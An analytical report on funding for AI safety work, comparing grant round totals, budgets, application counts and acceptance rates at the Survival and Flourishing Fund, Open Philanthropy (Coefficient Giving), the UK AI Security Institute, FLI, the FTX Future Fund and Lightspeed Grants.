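SFF's round totals seem to leave out Speculation Grants to applicants who then got no recommendation. The totals do include Speculation Grants that exceeded the eventual recommendation, by $0.85 million in 2024 and $0.59 million in 2025, but seven listed projects account for all of the excess in each year. If about 38 applicants in 2025 (120 minus 82) got a Speculation Grant and no recommendation, and each received at least $10,000, SFF gave away at least $380,000 more than the round's total.

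Both the number of projects and the typical recommendation have grown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announcement for the second half of that year lists 34 recipients in SFF's own part. The median recommendation was about $144,000 in 2024 and $240,000 in 2025. Some of the projects have little to do with AI. In 2025, SecureBio and SecureDNA, which work on preventing engineered pandemics, got recommendations totaling $2.25 million.

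### Round totals and advance estimates

Before each round, SFF estimates how much money it will distribute. The table compares these estimates with the totals SFF announced afterwards. "H1" and "H2" mean the first and second halves of the year.

| Round | Estimate | Total | Total as a share of the top estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | $1m–$2m | $2.01m | 101% |
| 2020-H1 | $0.8m–$1.5m | $1.82m | 121% |
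| 2020-H2 | $2.5m–$3m | $3.63m | 121% |
| 2021-H1 | $9m–$10m | $9.76m | 98% |
| 2021-H2 | $8m–$12m | $9.61m | 80% |
| 2022-H1 | $5m–$10m | $8.06m | 81% |
| 2022-H2 | $8m | $10m | 125% |
| 2023-H1 | $10m | $21m | 210% |
| 2023-H2, with Lightspeed Grants | $9m–$21m | $21.29m | 101% |
| 2024, main round | $5m–$15m | $19.86m | 132% |
| 2024, hardware round | $1m–$4m | $4.1m | 103% |
| 2025 | $10m–$20m | $34.92m | 175% |

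The hardware round was for work on flexHEGs, devices built into AI chips to enforce or verify limits on their use.

No round's total fell below its estimated range, and eight of the twelve exceeded it, not counting the second half of 2023, when the total included the Lightspeed money. In that round, SFF's own process recommended $9.16 million, near the bottom of the range. Lightspeed had already decided its grants, and SFF took them into account to avoid overfunding people who had applied to both. The rest of the total came from Speculation Grants that exceeded their recommendations and from $1 million that Tallinn had given to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on his own initiative.

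The top of the funding range in an SFF call is probably closer to the likely outcome than the middle. But the overruns are weak evidence about demand, because Tallinn settles the budget and its division among Recommenders only at the end of the round, after seeing what there is to fund. In 2025 most of the overrun came from the Freedom Track, whose Recommenders controlled $13.99 million against an estimate of $2–4 million. The Main Track reached $14.97 million against $6–12 million, while the Fairness Track fell short, with $1.8 million against $2–4 million. These figures don't show that more people interested in freedom applied than people interested in fairness, because Recommenders could fund applications outside their track's subject, and SFF says they did so often enough in 2025 to make the track totals less meaningful.

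The totals also do not show how much more the Recommenders would have liked to give, although SFF has published separate lists for other donors, such as *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

Some of the money goes to other grantmakers and appears again in their own figures when they pass it on. The totals for the second half of 2023 include $564,000 that SFF recommended for the Long-Term Future Fund through its own process, and the 2024 list includes $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy.

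In 2024 SFF also set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without asking for applications. Its grants would increase the fund's spending but not the number of applications received or accepted, so they would not affect its acceptance rate.

### What the 2025 total consists of

SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025. The $34.92 million in the table above adds the $0.59 million by which some Speculation Grants exceeded their recommendations. The $34.33 million breaks down as follows:

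| Part of the 2025 recommendations | Amount |
|---|---|
| New grants, still to be paid when SFF announced them | $18.42m |
| Already paid as Speculation Grants | $6.15m |
| Approved as Speculation Grants but not yet paid | $0.05m |
| New Matching Pledges | $8.83m |
| Speculation Grants that depended on matching donations | $0.88m |

Recipients would get the $9.71 million in the last two rows, 28% of the total, only if they raised money elsewhere. Even if they had raised nothing, the remaining $24.62 million would have exceeded the top of SFF's estimate.

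Matching Pledges were new in 2025. Each organisation that wanted one chose a deadline and a rate between 0.25 and 4, which was the number of dollars Tallinn would add for each dollar from other donors. The S-Process boosted these applicants because their grants would also bring in outside money. To receive a full $100,000 pledge, an organisation would need $50,000 in donations at a rate of 2, or $400,000 at a rate of 0.25.

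To collect the full $8.83 million pledged to them, the 29 organisations had to raise about $15.4 million. Four of them had chosen a rate of 0.25 and accounted for $9.1 million of the $15.4 million: the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research group FAR AI, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Effective Institutions Project. FAR AI had to raise almost $2.9 million to collect the full $719,000 pledged to it.

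The last deadline passed on 30 September 2026, but the announcement came out before the money was due, so it does not show how much of it recipients collected. If SFF paid everything that did not depend on matching, the final amount for 2025 is between about $25.2 million and $34.9 million. Some of the matching money may have come from donors who would have given it anyway, so the full $15.4 million would not necessarily have been new to the field.

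### The 2026 round

SFF planned to announce its 2026 main-round recommendations in September but does not appear to have published them by early October. It expects the results of the three theme rounds by the end of November. The advertised $20–40 million includes $14–28 million for the main round and $2–4 million for each theme.

The head of SFC reported that Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026 alone. In the whole 2025 round, projects that later got recommendations received about $7.7 million in Speculation Grants.

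With about 200 proposals, the main round's estimated funding comes to $70,000 to $140,000 per proposal, compared with about $286,000 recommended per proposal in 2025. The gap will narrow if Tallinn exceeds the estimate again, but the share of proposals recommended could still fall sharply. If SFF recommends 88 projects again, that would be 44% of those that reached the Recommenders, down from 73% the year before. Keeping the rate at 73% would require about 147 recommendations. Mowshowitz thought the process was already breaking down under the number of applications. He also said he would gladly have seen his choices get far more money than the round was going to have.

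## Expressions of interest at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's long application form keeps some weak submissions away. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, made applying easier in its technical AI safety call earlier that year by asking for a 300-word expression of interest. The call presumably drew many submissions, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the number. The only detailed count available for any of its calls is from 2022 and covers a community-building programme.

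### The technical call of 2025

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) covered 21 research areas, including jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent) and methods for reading a model's internal workings. Open Philanthropy starred eight areas as favourites and warned of a high bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on AI risk, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. An applicant's odds therefore depended heavily on the subject, and a single acceptance rate for the whole call would not show these differences.

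Open Philanthropy expected grants to range from $50,000 to $5 million, so its planned $40 million could have funded anywhere from eight to 800 grants. It also had substantially more money available if the applications were good enough. An additional good applicant could therefore lead to an additional grant, whereas under a fixed budget it would lower the odds for everyone else.

Open Philanthropy aimed to answer each expression of interest within two weeks, and then asked promising applicants for research plans, a timeline and a budget. The call closed on 15 April. During the three-month extension for resubmissions, Open Philanthropy also accepted late submissions from other applicants but set a high bar for considering them, so a total counted in July would include some late entries that were unlikely to succeed.

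### Why a short form lowers the rate

Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance work had the same two stages and came with time estimates. Open Philanthropy suggested spending at most an hour on the expression of interest and expected a full proposal to take two to six hours, assuming the applicant already had a plan. If the first stage takes the full hour, an applicant's average time is:

Expected hours = 1 + (chance of an invitation × hours for the full proposal)

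| Chance of an invitation | Expected hours with a short first stage | Hours if everyone wrote a full proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2–1.6 | 2–6 |
| 50% | 2–4 | 2–6 |
| 90% | 2.8–6.4 | 2–6 |

If the short form takes an hour, it saves time on average for anyone whose chance of an invitation is below 1 − 1/h, where h is the number of hours a full proposal takes. The threshold is 50% for a two-hour proposal and 83% for a six-hour one. People who are almost certain of an invitation lose a little time. Those with a slim chance save most of the time a full proposal would take, so most of the extra submissions that a short form attracts should come from people unlikely to be invited.

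Suppose a funder requires full proposals, receives 300 and funds 60, an acceptance rate of 20%. It then switches to expressions of interest and receives the same 300 projects plus 500 others, including long shots, second and third ideas from the same people, and projects whose applicants might not take the money. If it funds 20 of the 500 and still funds 60 of the original 300, its acceptance rate falls to 10% (80 of 800), although it makes more grants than before.

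The technical call invited all three kinds of extra submission. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a researcher who requests start-up money for a university post while still considering a job in industry.

Some of the extra submissions will be good, and Open Philanthropy wanted researchers who had barely thought about these topics to apply. But the number of 300-word submissions mostly shows how many people will write a page for a chance of funding. To learn how much money good projects could use, the funder also needs to know how many applicants it invited to the second stage and what budgets they proposed.

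A broad scope can lower the acceptance rate too. Open Philanthropy once ran a call for benchmarks (standard tests) of AI agents alongside a broader call open to projects from many fields. It told applicants that it was more likely to reject proposals to the broader call, because they would vary more in how well they served its priorities.

### What the technical call led to

The closest thing to a published result is in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), where Alexander Berger wrote that the call had helped raise giving on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. These figures cover the whole technical programme, and he did not say how much of the money or how many of the grants came from the call.

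The average technical grant in 2025 was at most about $785,000, and at that size the $40 million Open Philanthropy planned to spend on the call would have paid for about 50 grants. If the call spent only that amount, the rest of the programme gave $117 million, two and a half times the total for 2024. Either the call went well over its plan or the other technical grants also grew very quickly.

The public grants database is of limited help. An outside reader sorted the technical grants listed for 2024 by subject and estimated that two-thirds of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, mostly for work related to the benchmarks call. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed that many 2024 grants came from that call, but pointed out that the website did not list all of that year's approvals.

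A grant's subject was a useful clue to whether it came from the benchmarks call because that call was narrow. The 2025 call's 21 areas cover so much of technical AI safety that a grant on almost any topic might have come from it, and Open Philanthropy also expected to fund some projects outside those areas.

The database's labels also complicate totals by programme. Some grants that train or recruit technical researchers belong to a separate capacity-building programme. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving renamed its main AI programme from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) says the new name reflects the full scope of the programme's work.

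### The AI governance call

Before Open Philanthropy published the technical call, the easy first stage of its AI governance call had already overwhelmed its staff. The governance call invited proposals for policy research, training programmes and support for existing organisations. Open Philanthropy set no minimum or maximum number of grants and intended to fund anything above its bar. Staff did not know how much interest to expect and planned to keep the form open indefinitely.

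On 16 October 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it had received more applications than its staff could handle. It kept the call open but raised the bar for advancing both expressions of interest and full proposals. An acceptance rate for the whole call would therefore combine decisions made under two standards, and the rate could fall after October 2024 even if the applications were no worse.

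On 25 January 2026, Coefficient Giving closed the governance call it had opened under its old name, Open Philanthropy. It wanted its staff to spend less time on the call and more time looking for gaps in the field themselves. It said it would probably open more governance calls but had not decided when. It does not appear to have published how many people applied or how many it funded.

Two of the call's rules would affect how to read any figures from it. Open Philanthropy advised existing grantees to contact their grantmaker directly, so some renewals may not have been counted, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund's figures include them. Open Philanthropy also preferred that projects costing less than $200,000 a year go to other funders, but welcomed them if another funder had turned them down, so the small projects in the pool were more likely than usual to have been rejected elsewhere. Both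 rules would tend to lower the call's acceptance rate.

The outcome also depended on other donors. Open Philanthropy thought applicants were substantially more likely to get money if they let it share their materials with the other philanthropists it advised, who together would probably give more than $50 million to the area in 2024. But those donors did not act on most of its recommendations, and it warned that some proposals its staff liked would go unfunded.

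### Capacity building and the 2022 count

Open Philanthropy's call for capacity-building work covered training programmes, events, local groups and media that bring people into the field or inform the debate about advanced AI. Applicants submitted a single application, with no expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to make most decisions within eight weeks. It encouraged people to apply if they were unsure whether their project was in scope, and staff could redirect an application to another team's call. Open Philanthropy gave no application counts when it described the programme.

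Berger's letter gives a 4–7% admission rate for MATS, a research training programme that Coefficient Giving funds. This is the share of applicants who get a training place, so it does not indicate the chance of getting a grant.

The capacity-building call partly replaced a 2021 call for outreach projects, and that older programme is the one with a detailed count. A member of its staff gave the figures in August 2022, in a public update that also invited more proposals. The update puts the number of applications at 93 in one place and 94 in another. The breakdown adds up to 94:

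| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Apparently unrelated to effective altruism or longtermism | about 24 |
| Funded | 25 |
| Rejected | 28 |
| Referred to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund | 15 |
| Still under evaluation | 1 |
| Apparently withdrawn | 1 |

The programme funded 27% of all applications (25 of 94) and 36% of the relevant ones (25 of 70). The most favourable figure quoted is 47%, or 25 of the 53 applications that staff either funded or rejected. A Long-Term Future Fund manager cited it as evidence that his fund's rate of about 50%, excluding desk rejections, was normal. That comparison depends on excluding the 15 referrals. Counting them as unfunded applications lowers the rate to 37% (25 of 68).

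The call was for projects that would get more people working to improve the long-term future, so none of these percentages describes technical AI safety research. Grant recipients included a student essay contest, a new magazine, a summer programme for competitive debaters, and translations of effective altruism articles into Portuguese and Japanese. Some projects to recruit AI safety researchers were eligible, but the count does not separate them from the rest.

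The form was also short here, as the first stage required only a project description of fewer than 750 words. About a quarter of the applications were off topic, similar to the share the Long-Term Future Fund desk-rejected in early 2021 and over the sixteen months to April 2023. Any of the 15 referred projects that went on to that fund may also be counted in its application totals.

The programme gave out more than $5 million, an average of at least $200,000 if all of it went to the 25 funded projects. In 2022 its staff thought it was limited by the number and quality of applications, not by money. Two years later, the governance team had more strong applications than it could handle.

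### Calls and totals in 2026

Coefficient Giving opened at least two calls related to AI in 2026. One was for work on global health and wellbeing as AI advances, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, rather than for AI safety research. Coefficient Giving expected to allocate $10–30 million through this call and accepted applications until 21 August, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

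The other, described in Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, seeks founders for ambitious new AI safety initiatives. It does not seem to have published application figures yet. Coefficient Giving launched it in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which also gives totals for a wider set of grants than Berger's letter does:

| Grants | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
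|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46m | $157m | – |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |

Giving roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025 on one measure and doubled on the other. Comparing the first row's $46 million for 2024 with the second row's $351 million for 2025 would wrongly suggest almost eightfold growth, because the rows use different measures. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across the wider portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its giving to all causes was on track to reach $2 billion in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, so AI would account for about half.

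Much of this growth comes from a few very large grants, which are a poor guide to the odds in an open call. Resolution, a new organisation that will expand alignment research, was approved for $160 million, more than the technical programme gave in all of 2025. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, are in line for more than $70 million over two years and $68 million over three years, respectively. Twelve days after first speaking with the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The four grants total at least $308 million. Coefficient Giving's staff had encouraged some grantees, including Redwood and Epoch, to propose bigger plans.

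Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its work, so more money would not necessarily raise its acceptance rate. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Even so, it expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. A staff member wrote in a hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few people could find and vet projects for them.

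Even a large number of applications can leave many topics without a good one. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving staff wrote that they and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Their examples include policy work in important but neglected countries and projects to develop better model specifications, which set out how an AI model should behave. A researcher proposing one of these projects may have much better odds than someone entering a crowded field, but Coefficient Giving's published figures cannot show whether this is so.

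## Open calls by the UK AI Security Institute and other funders

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the first round of its Alignment Project, a two-stage call much like Coefficient Giving's, but AISI has published a count for every stage. Usable figures are also available for AISI's smaller programmes and a few one-off calls by other funders, although some take work to reconstruct.

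### The Alignment Project's first round

The call opened on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and narrowed them down as follows:

| Stage | Projects | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 800+ | – | 100% |
| Invited to submit a full proposal | 101 | at most 12.6% | at most 12.6% |
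| Funded | 60 | 59.4% | at most 7.5% |

Some of the rates are upper limits because AISI reported only that it received "800+" applications, but the uncertainty is small. If it received 899, about the most that "800+" could reasonably mean, it shortlisted 11.2% of them and funded 6.7%.

The first-stage application was an expression of interest, longer than Open Philanthropy's 300-word one. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants had up to 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and a timetable, and 200 for the budget. They also listed their five most relevant publications or other research outputs. People with half-formed ideas were probably less likely to fill in this form than Open Philanthropy's, though AISI encouraged people to apply if they were unsure whether their project was in scope.

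Applicants had to confirm that they met the eligibility rules before they could continue with the online form. The guidance required them to name a university, a registered non-profit or a company. According to UK AISI's *How to apply* page on the project's website, however, independent teams could apply. Researchers without an institution may therefore have reached different conclusions about whether they qualified, depending on which document they read.

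AISI planned to remove ineligible applications and score the rest on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team could deliver with the resources it requested. It scheduled the results for 17 September, a week after the deadline. If it kept to that schedule, it processed more than 110 applications a day, including the weekend. The Long-Term Future Fund has calculated an acceptance rate that excludes desk rejections, but nobody can do the same for AISI because it has not published how many applications failed the eligibility check.

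Shortlisted applicants received four weeks of help from an assigned Research Sponsor. UK AISI had a separate panel, rather than the sponsors, judge the proposals, and each organisation in the funding coalition could also score them by its own criteria. A proposal that did not appeal to one funder might therefore still have appealed to another.

The 59% success rate at the second stage covers only the applicants who got that help. AISI has not explained what happened to the other 41 shortlisted projects. Some may have withdrawn or failed the financial and legal checks rather than being rejected on merit.

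The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, so applicants in at least 34 of the 42 countries won nothing. Without the number of applications from each country, it isn't possible to tell whether those applicants had an unusually low success rate or there were just few of them.

### Whether AISI awarded £27 million

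The UK AI Security Institute announced £27 million in available funding, but the programme's home page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, describes that sum as already awarded to over 60 projects in the first round.

The announcement may be the safer guide. The coalition had a little over £15 million when the call opened, and AISI reported the other £12 million on the day it named the winners. AISI also planned to open another round that summer, which would have needed money. Government Technology reported that the £27 million "will now be made available".

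But the home page must be the newer of the two, because it no longer includes the plan for a summer round. AISI now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although it expects to run other academic grant programmes. If the new partners' money went to first-round projects after all, that would explain both the higher figure and the lack of a second round.

The grant sizes don't show whether the first round used £27 million or only the original £15 million. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so 60 of them could have cost anything from about £3 million to £60 million. The average would be £450,000 if the round used £27 million and £250,000 if it used £15 million, and both are plausible. The coalition also offered computing credits, and AISI does not explain whether the total includes their value.

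AISI's later statement that it awarded the £27 million is some evidence that it did, but confirming this would require a list of grant amounts. Whatever the total, it is the amount committed, which AISI normally pays out over the life of each grant, monthly in arrears, once a project has reported on its milestones.

### AISI's Systemic Safety Grants and Challenge Fund

AISI had already run a competition for research on a different subject, protecting the services and infrastructure in which people use AI. It announced the Systemic Safety Grants at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* gives these counts:

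| Stage | Projects | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | over 300 | – | 100% |
| Shortlisted | 82 | at most 27.3% | at most 27.3% |
| Funded | 20 | 24.4% | at most 6.7% |

More than 150 outside reviewers drew up a shortlist of 82 projects, which an expert panel assessed before AISI made the final choice. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, two of the UK's public research funders, led the evaluation.

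The overall acceptance rate of the Systemic Safety Grants is close to that of the Alignment Project, but the Alignment Project shortlisted a smaller share of its applicants. About one in four shortlisted projects received funding from the Systemic Safety Grants, compared with about three in five from the Alignment Project. If the Alignment Project had shortlisted the same share of applicants as the Systemic Safety Grants, it would have had about 220 full proposals instead of 101, and its sponsors would have had more than twice as many applicants to help. AISI may have kept the shortlist small for that reason, though it has not said so.

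The programme had little to do with alignment. The winners included projects on AI in telecoms networks, court decisions and workplaces with dangerous machinery. The first-named organisation on all 20 awards is British, although applications also came from abroad and a few of the winning teams had partners in Canada or Australia. The acceptance rate for applications led from outside the UK may therefore have been far below 6.7%, but AISI has not published how many such applications it received.

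Each grant was worth up to £200,000, so the programme awarded at most £4 million.

There is only a partial count of applications to AISI's Challenge Fund, which supported work on safe AI development more broadly. UK AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports over a hundred in the fund's first three months, though the wording is garbled and might mean several hundred. It gives no number of awards, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated.

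An acceptance rate calculated three months after the fund opened on 5 March 2025 would have meant little anyway. UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund*, the programme's listing on a government website, allowed up to 12 weeks for a decision on each expression of interest, so only people who applied in the first week or two were certain to be due an answer by then. The fund stayed open until 1 August, according to a notice published by Contracts Finder (2025), a government site that advertises public contracts.

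AISI also changed the programme while it was running. It first planned to pay researchers only when their projects were finished, which is hard on small organisations, but moved to monthly payments after complaints. It revised its list of priority subjects, published clearer rules on costs and invited people to apply again. A full count of applications to the fund would therefore include some projects twice and combine applications written under two sets of rules.

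### The Future of Life Institute's call in 2015

The oldest usable figures come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In 2015 it ran a grant program, funded mainly by Elon Musk, that Open Philanthropy considered the first formal request for proposals in AI safety. FLI received about 300 applications and invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals (Tegmark, 2015, *AI grant results*). It chose 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

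About 75 of the 300 applicants were invited, and 37 of those invited won a grant. The acceptance rate was about 49% among invited applicants and 12% overall.

Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 to the call, which may have raised the acceptance rate. Musk's money for this round was capped at $6 million, and about eight of the 37 eventual winners were below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Without those eight, FLI would have funded 29 projects, an acceptance rate of just under 10%. Open Philanthropy thought FLI might still have funded some of them by cutting other grants, so the contribution raised the rate by between zero and about 2.7 percentage points.

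The number of full proposals FLI requested also depended on the expected budget, so FLI asked Open Philanthropy for a rough estimate of its contribution before choosing whom to invite.

FLI also kept the grants small. On the advice of its expert reviewers, it told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Smaller budgets let a fund approve more projects, which raises its acceptance rate, but several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing because the money no longer justified the work. Those applicants stayed in, but some proposals that Open Philanthropy considered strong, from leading institutions, were missing from the second round, perhaps for the same reason. If several finalists withdrew, the success rate among those who submitted a full proposal was above 49%.

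Many of the winning projects ran for three years at an average of about $60,000 a year. This surprised Open Philanthropy, which would have expected a single graduate student to cost more.

In FLI's 2015 call, ten proposals that Open Philanthropy believed would otherwise have been rejected at the first stage did nearly as well in the second round as the other invited proposals. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued for inviting 11 proposals, and FLI invited these ten. Four of them won grants (40%), compared with 33 of the other 65 (about 51%).

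Ten proposals are too few to prove much, and Amodei also sat on the panel that made the final decisions, so he could support the proposals he favoured twice. Still, the result suggests that the first-stage reviewers rejected some proposals about as good as those they let through. A first-stage rejection in a call like this is therefore weaker evidence about a project's quality than the applicant might assume.

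### The FTX Future Fund's open call in 2022

The Future Fund, the charitable fund of the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened a three-week call on 28 February 2022 and advertised it heavily on Twitter. FTX Future Fund (2022) reported over 1,700 applications and 69 grants, an acceptance rate of 4%. That update, published in June, gives the total awarded as both $26 million and $27 million. A few applications were still pending then, so the final number of grants may have been slightly higher.

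The fund is unusual in having published success rates according to the score that its first reviewers gave, out of ten. The rates overlap, because applications scoring six or more also count among those scoring four or more. Separating them gives approximate numbers for each band:

| First reviewer's score | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | about 340 | about 61 | 18% |
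| 4 up to 6 | about 390 | about 5 | about 1% |
| Below 4 | about 970 | about 3 | under 1% |
| All | over 1,700 | 69 | 4% |

The two middle rows could be off by several grants because the fund rounded its percentages, but the pattern is still clear. About nine in ten grants went to the one-fifth of applications that the first reviewers thought worth considering fairly closely, and almost all the others were rejected.

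The fund said that proposals closely matching its priorities had an acceptance rate much higher than 4%, but it did not publish that rate. The first reviewers saw no plausible case for funding 57% of the applications. Excluding those raises the acceptance rate only to 9%, far below the 50% that the Long-Term Future Fund reported, excluding desk rejections, for a period that includes the same months.

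The call covered many subjects, including pandemics, economic growth and great-power relations. Only 15 of the 69 grants, worth about $5 million, were for AI. The fund did not publish the number of AI applications, so the 4% acceptance rate cannot be taken as the rate for AI safety projects.

The Future Fund also gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, their own budgets to recommend grants from. Regrantors accounted for 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants, four times as many as the open call. A researcher who knew a regrantor may have had a good chance of funding without submitting one of the 1,700 applications.

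The FTX Future Fund was disappointed with the call. It had hoped that technology founders from outside its usual circles would start new projects, but most of the applications that interested it came from people already in the field or in the effective altruism community. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar granted as the open call. The fund did not plan to repeat the call in the next couple of months. FTX went bankrupt that November, so some of the 69 grantees may not have received everything the fund had approved.

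### Lightspeed Grants in 2023

Lightspeed Grants was a one-off round in the summer of 2023, with a budget of $5 million and Jaan Tallinn as its largest donor. It used a minimal application form, open for 30 days, and welcomed requests from $5,000 to $5 million. Oliver Habryka, who ran the round, said it received about 600 requests. One reader of the launch post said the form was highly compatible with the Long-Term Future Fund's, so many people may have sent the same project to both funds.

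The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement for the second half of 2023 lists 95 projects with a Lightspeed award, an acceptance rate of about 16%. The awards total $9.62 million, almost twice the original budget, and half were for about $55,000 or less.

Lightspeed awarded the money in two tranches. The first-tranche amounts on the list add up to about $5.7 million for 68 projects, close to the total Lightspeed had planned to spend. The second tranche funded 27 more projects and gave more money to many of the first 68. Lightspeed accepted 16% of the 600 applications, but would have accepted 11% if it had not found more money after the first tranche.

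Five of the 95 successful projects got less than $5,000, the smallest request that Lightspeed had invited, and two of those got $1,000. The applicants had presumably asked for more and received only part of it. Excluding these five projects lowers the acceptance rate to 15%.

Another three projects gained no money from their Lightspeed awards, because the organisers deducted the larger Speculation Grants that the projects had already received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list also overstates the number of successful people, because one researcher is named on three projects. One of those projects, a study of vegan nutrition, is unrelated to AI. An award of about $198,000 went to the Long-Term Future Fund.

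### Comparing the calls

The table sets out the calls in the order in which they opened. An asterisk marks a number calculated from the funder's own figures.

| Call | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded | Acceptance rate | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | about 300 | about 75* | 37 | about 12%* | about $7m | Tegmark; Kumar |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | over 1,700 | – | 69 | 4% | $26m–$27m | FTX Future Fund |
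| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | about 600 | – | 95* | about 16%* | $9.62m | Habryka; Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| AISI Systemic Safety Grants, 2024 | over 300 | 82 | 20 | at most 6.7%* | at most £4m* | UK AISI |
| AISI Challenge Fund, 2025 | over 100 in three months | – | – | – | – | UK AISI |
| AISI Alignment Project, 2025 | over 800 | 101 | 60 | at most 7.5%* | £27m, awarded or available | UK AI Security Institute; UK AISI |

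The five calls for which an acceptance rate is available funded between 4% and 16% of applications. These rates count every application, so they are comparable with the Long-Term Future Fund's rates that include desk rejections, but not with the higher rates the fund sometimes quoted.

In the three calls with a shortlist, most unsuccessful applicants were rejected at the first stage. That stage eliminated about 75% of applications to FLI, at least 73% of those to the Systemic Safety Grants and at least 87% of those to the Alignment Project.

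The share of applications that concern AI safety differs between funders. Applications to the Alignment Project had to be about keeping AI systems aligned with human intent or under control, and AISI rejected those that were not relevant. The FLI call covered law, economics and policy as well as computer science, and the Future Fund and Lightspeed also funded work unrelated to AI. The Alignment Project's 7.5% is probably the most relevant figure in the table for somebody planning a technical alignment project at a university, though AISI does not expect to offer university researchers the same opportunity in 2026.

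Two newer calls may produce comparable figures. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that backs the Alignment Project, took proposals for its Science of Trustworthy AI programme until 17 May 2026 and promised decisions in the summer. It does not appear to have published how many proposals it received. Schmidt Sciences is also managing a joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems behave towards each other and towards people. According to the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, that call closed on 8 August and applicants should hear in the autumn.

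Both calls sort proposals into tiers by budget. The Schmidt Sciences programme has one tier for up to $1 million and another for $1 million to $5 million, and the joint call has one for up to $300,000 and another for $300,000 to $1 million. If the funders publish results by tier, applicants will be able to see whether a larger request lowers their chances, which they can't determine from the earlier calls' figures.

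## Amounts requested against amounts granted

Funders almost never publish the total amount their applicants requested. Only two AI safety rounds seem to have a published total, and both were reported informally, one by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in a 2015 blog post and the other by Oliver Habryka in a forum comment about Lightspeed Grants in 2023.

### The two published totals

| Round | Money requested | Money granted | Funded share | Acceptance rate |
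|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | about $100m | about $7m | about 7% | about 12% |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023, default requests | about $150m | $9.62m | 6.4% | about 16% |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023, maximum requests | about $350m | $9.62m | 2.7% | about 16% |

The funded share is well below the acceptance rate in both rounds because the average award was smaller than the average request. FLI's applicants requested an average of about $333,000, and its grantees received an average of about $189,000. At Lightspeed, the average request was $250,000 (using default requests) and the average award was $101,000. Large requests failed more often, grantees received only part of what they requested, or both. Nobody has published the individual requests, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

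The $100 million that Tegmark reported as requested from FLI covers all 300 or so first-stage applications. According to Open Philanthropy, the call invited proposals for new policy centres as well as for projects by individuals and small teams, so a few centres may account for a good part of the total. FLI advised finalists to keep their proposals small, which probably lowered the later budgets. If the quarter of applicants invited to the next stage had asked for a quarter of the money, the awards would have covered 28% of their requests.

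Lightspeed has two request totals because its applicants gave both a default request and the maximum they could use. Based on the list published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Speculation Grants replaced about $0.45 million of the awards. Excluding that amount lowers the funded share of default requests from 6.4% to 6.1%.

One rejected applicant, who had been told of Lightspeed's original $5 million budget and the $150 million requested, wrote that only about 3% of applications could be funded. That figure is the share of the requested money that the budget could cover. Lightspeed funded about one application in six.

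Both funders set a rough budget before they saw the requests, so a funded share of 6% or 7% mostly reflects the size of each budget and how widely the call circulated. It is weak evidence of how many projects deserved funding.

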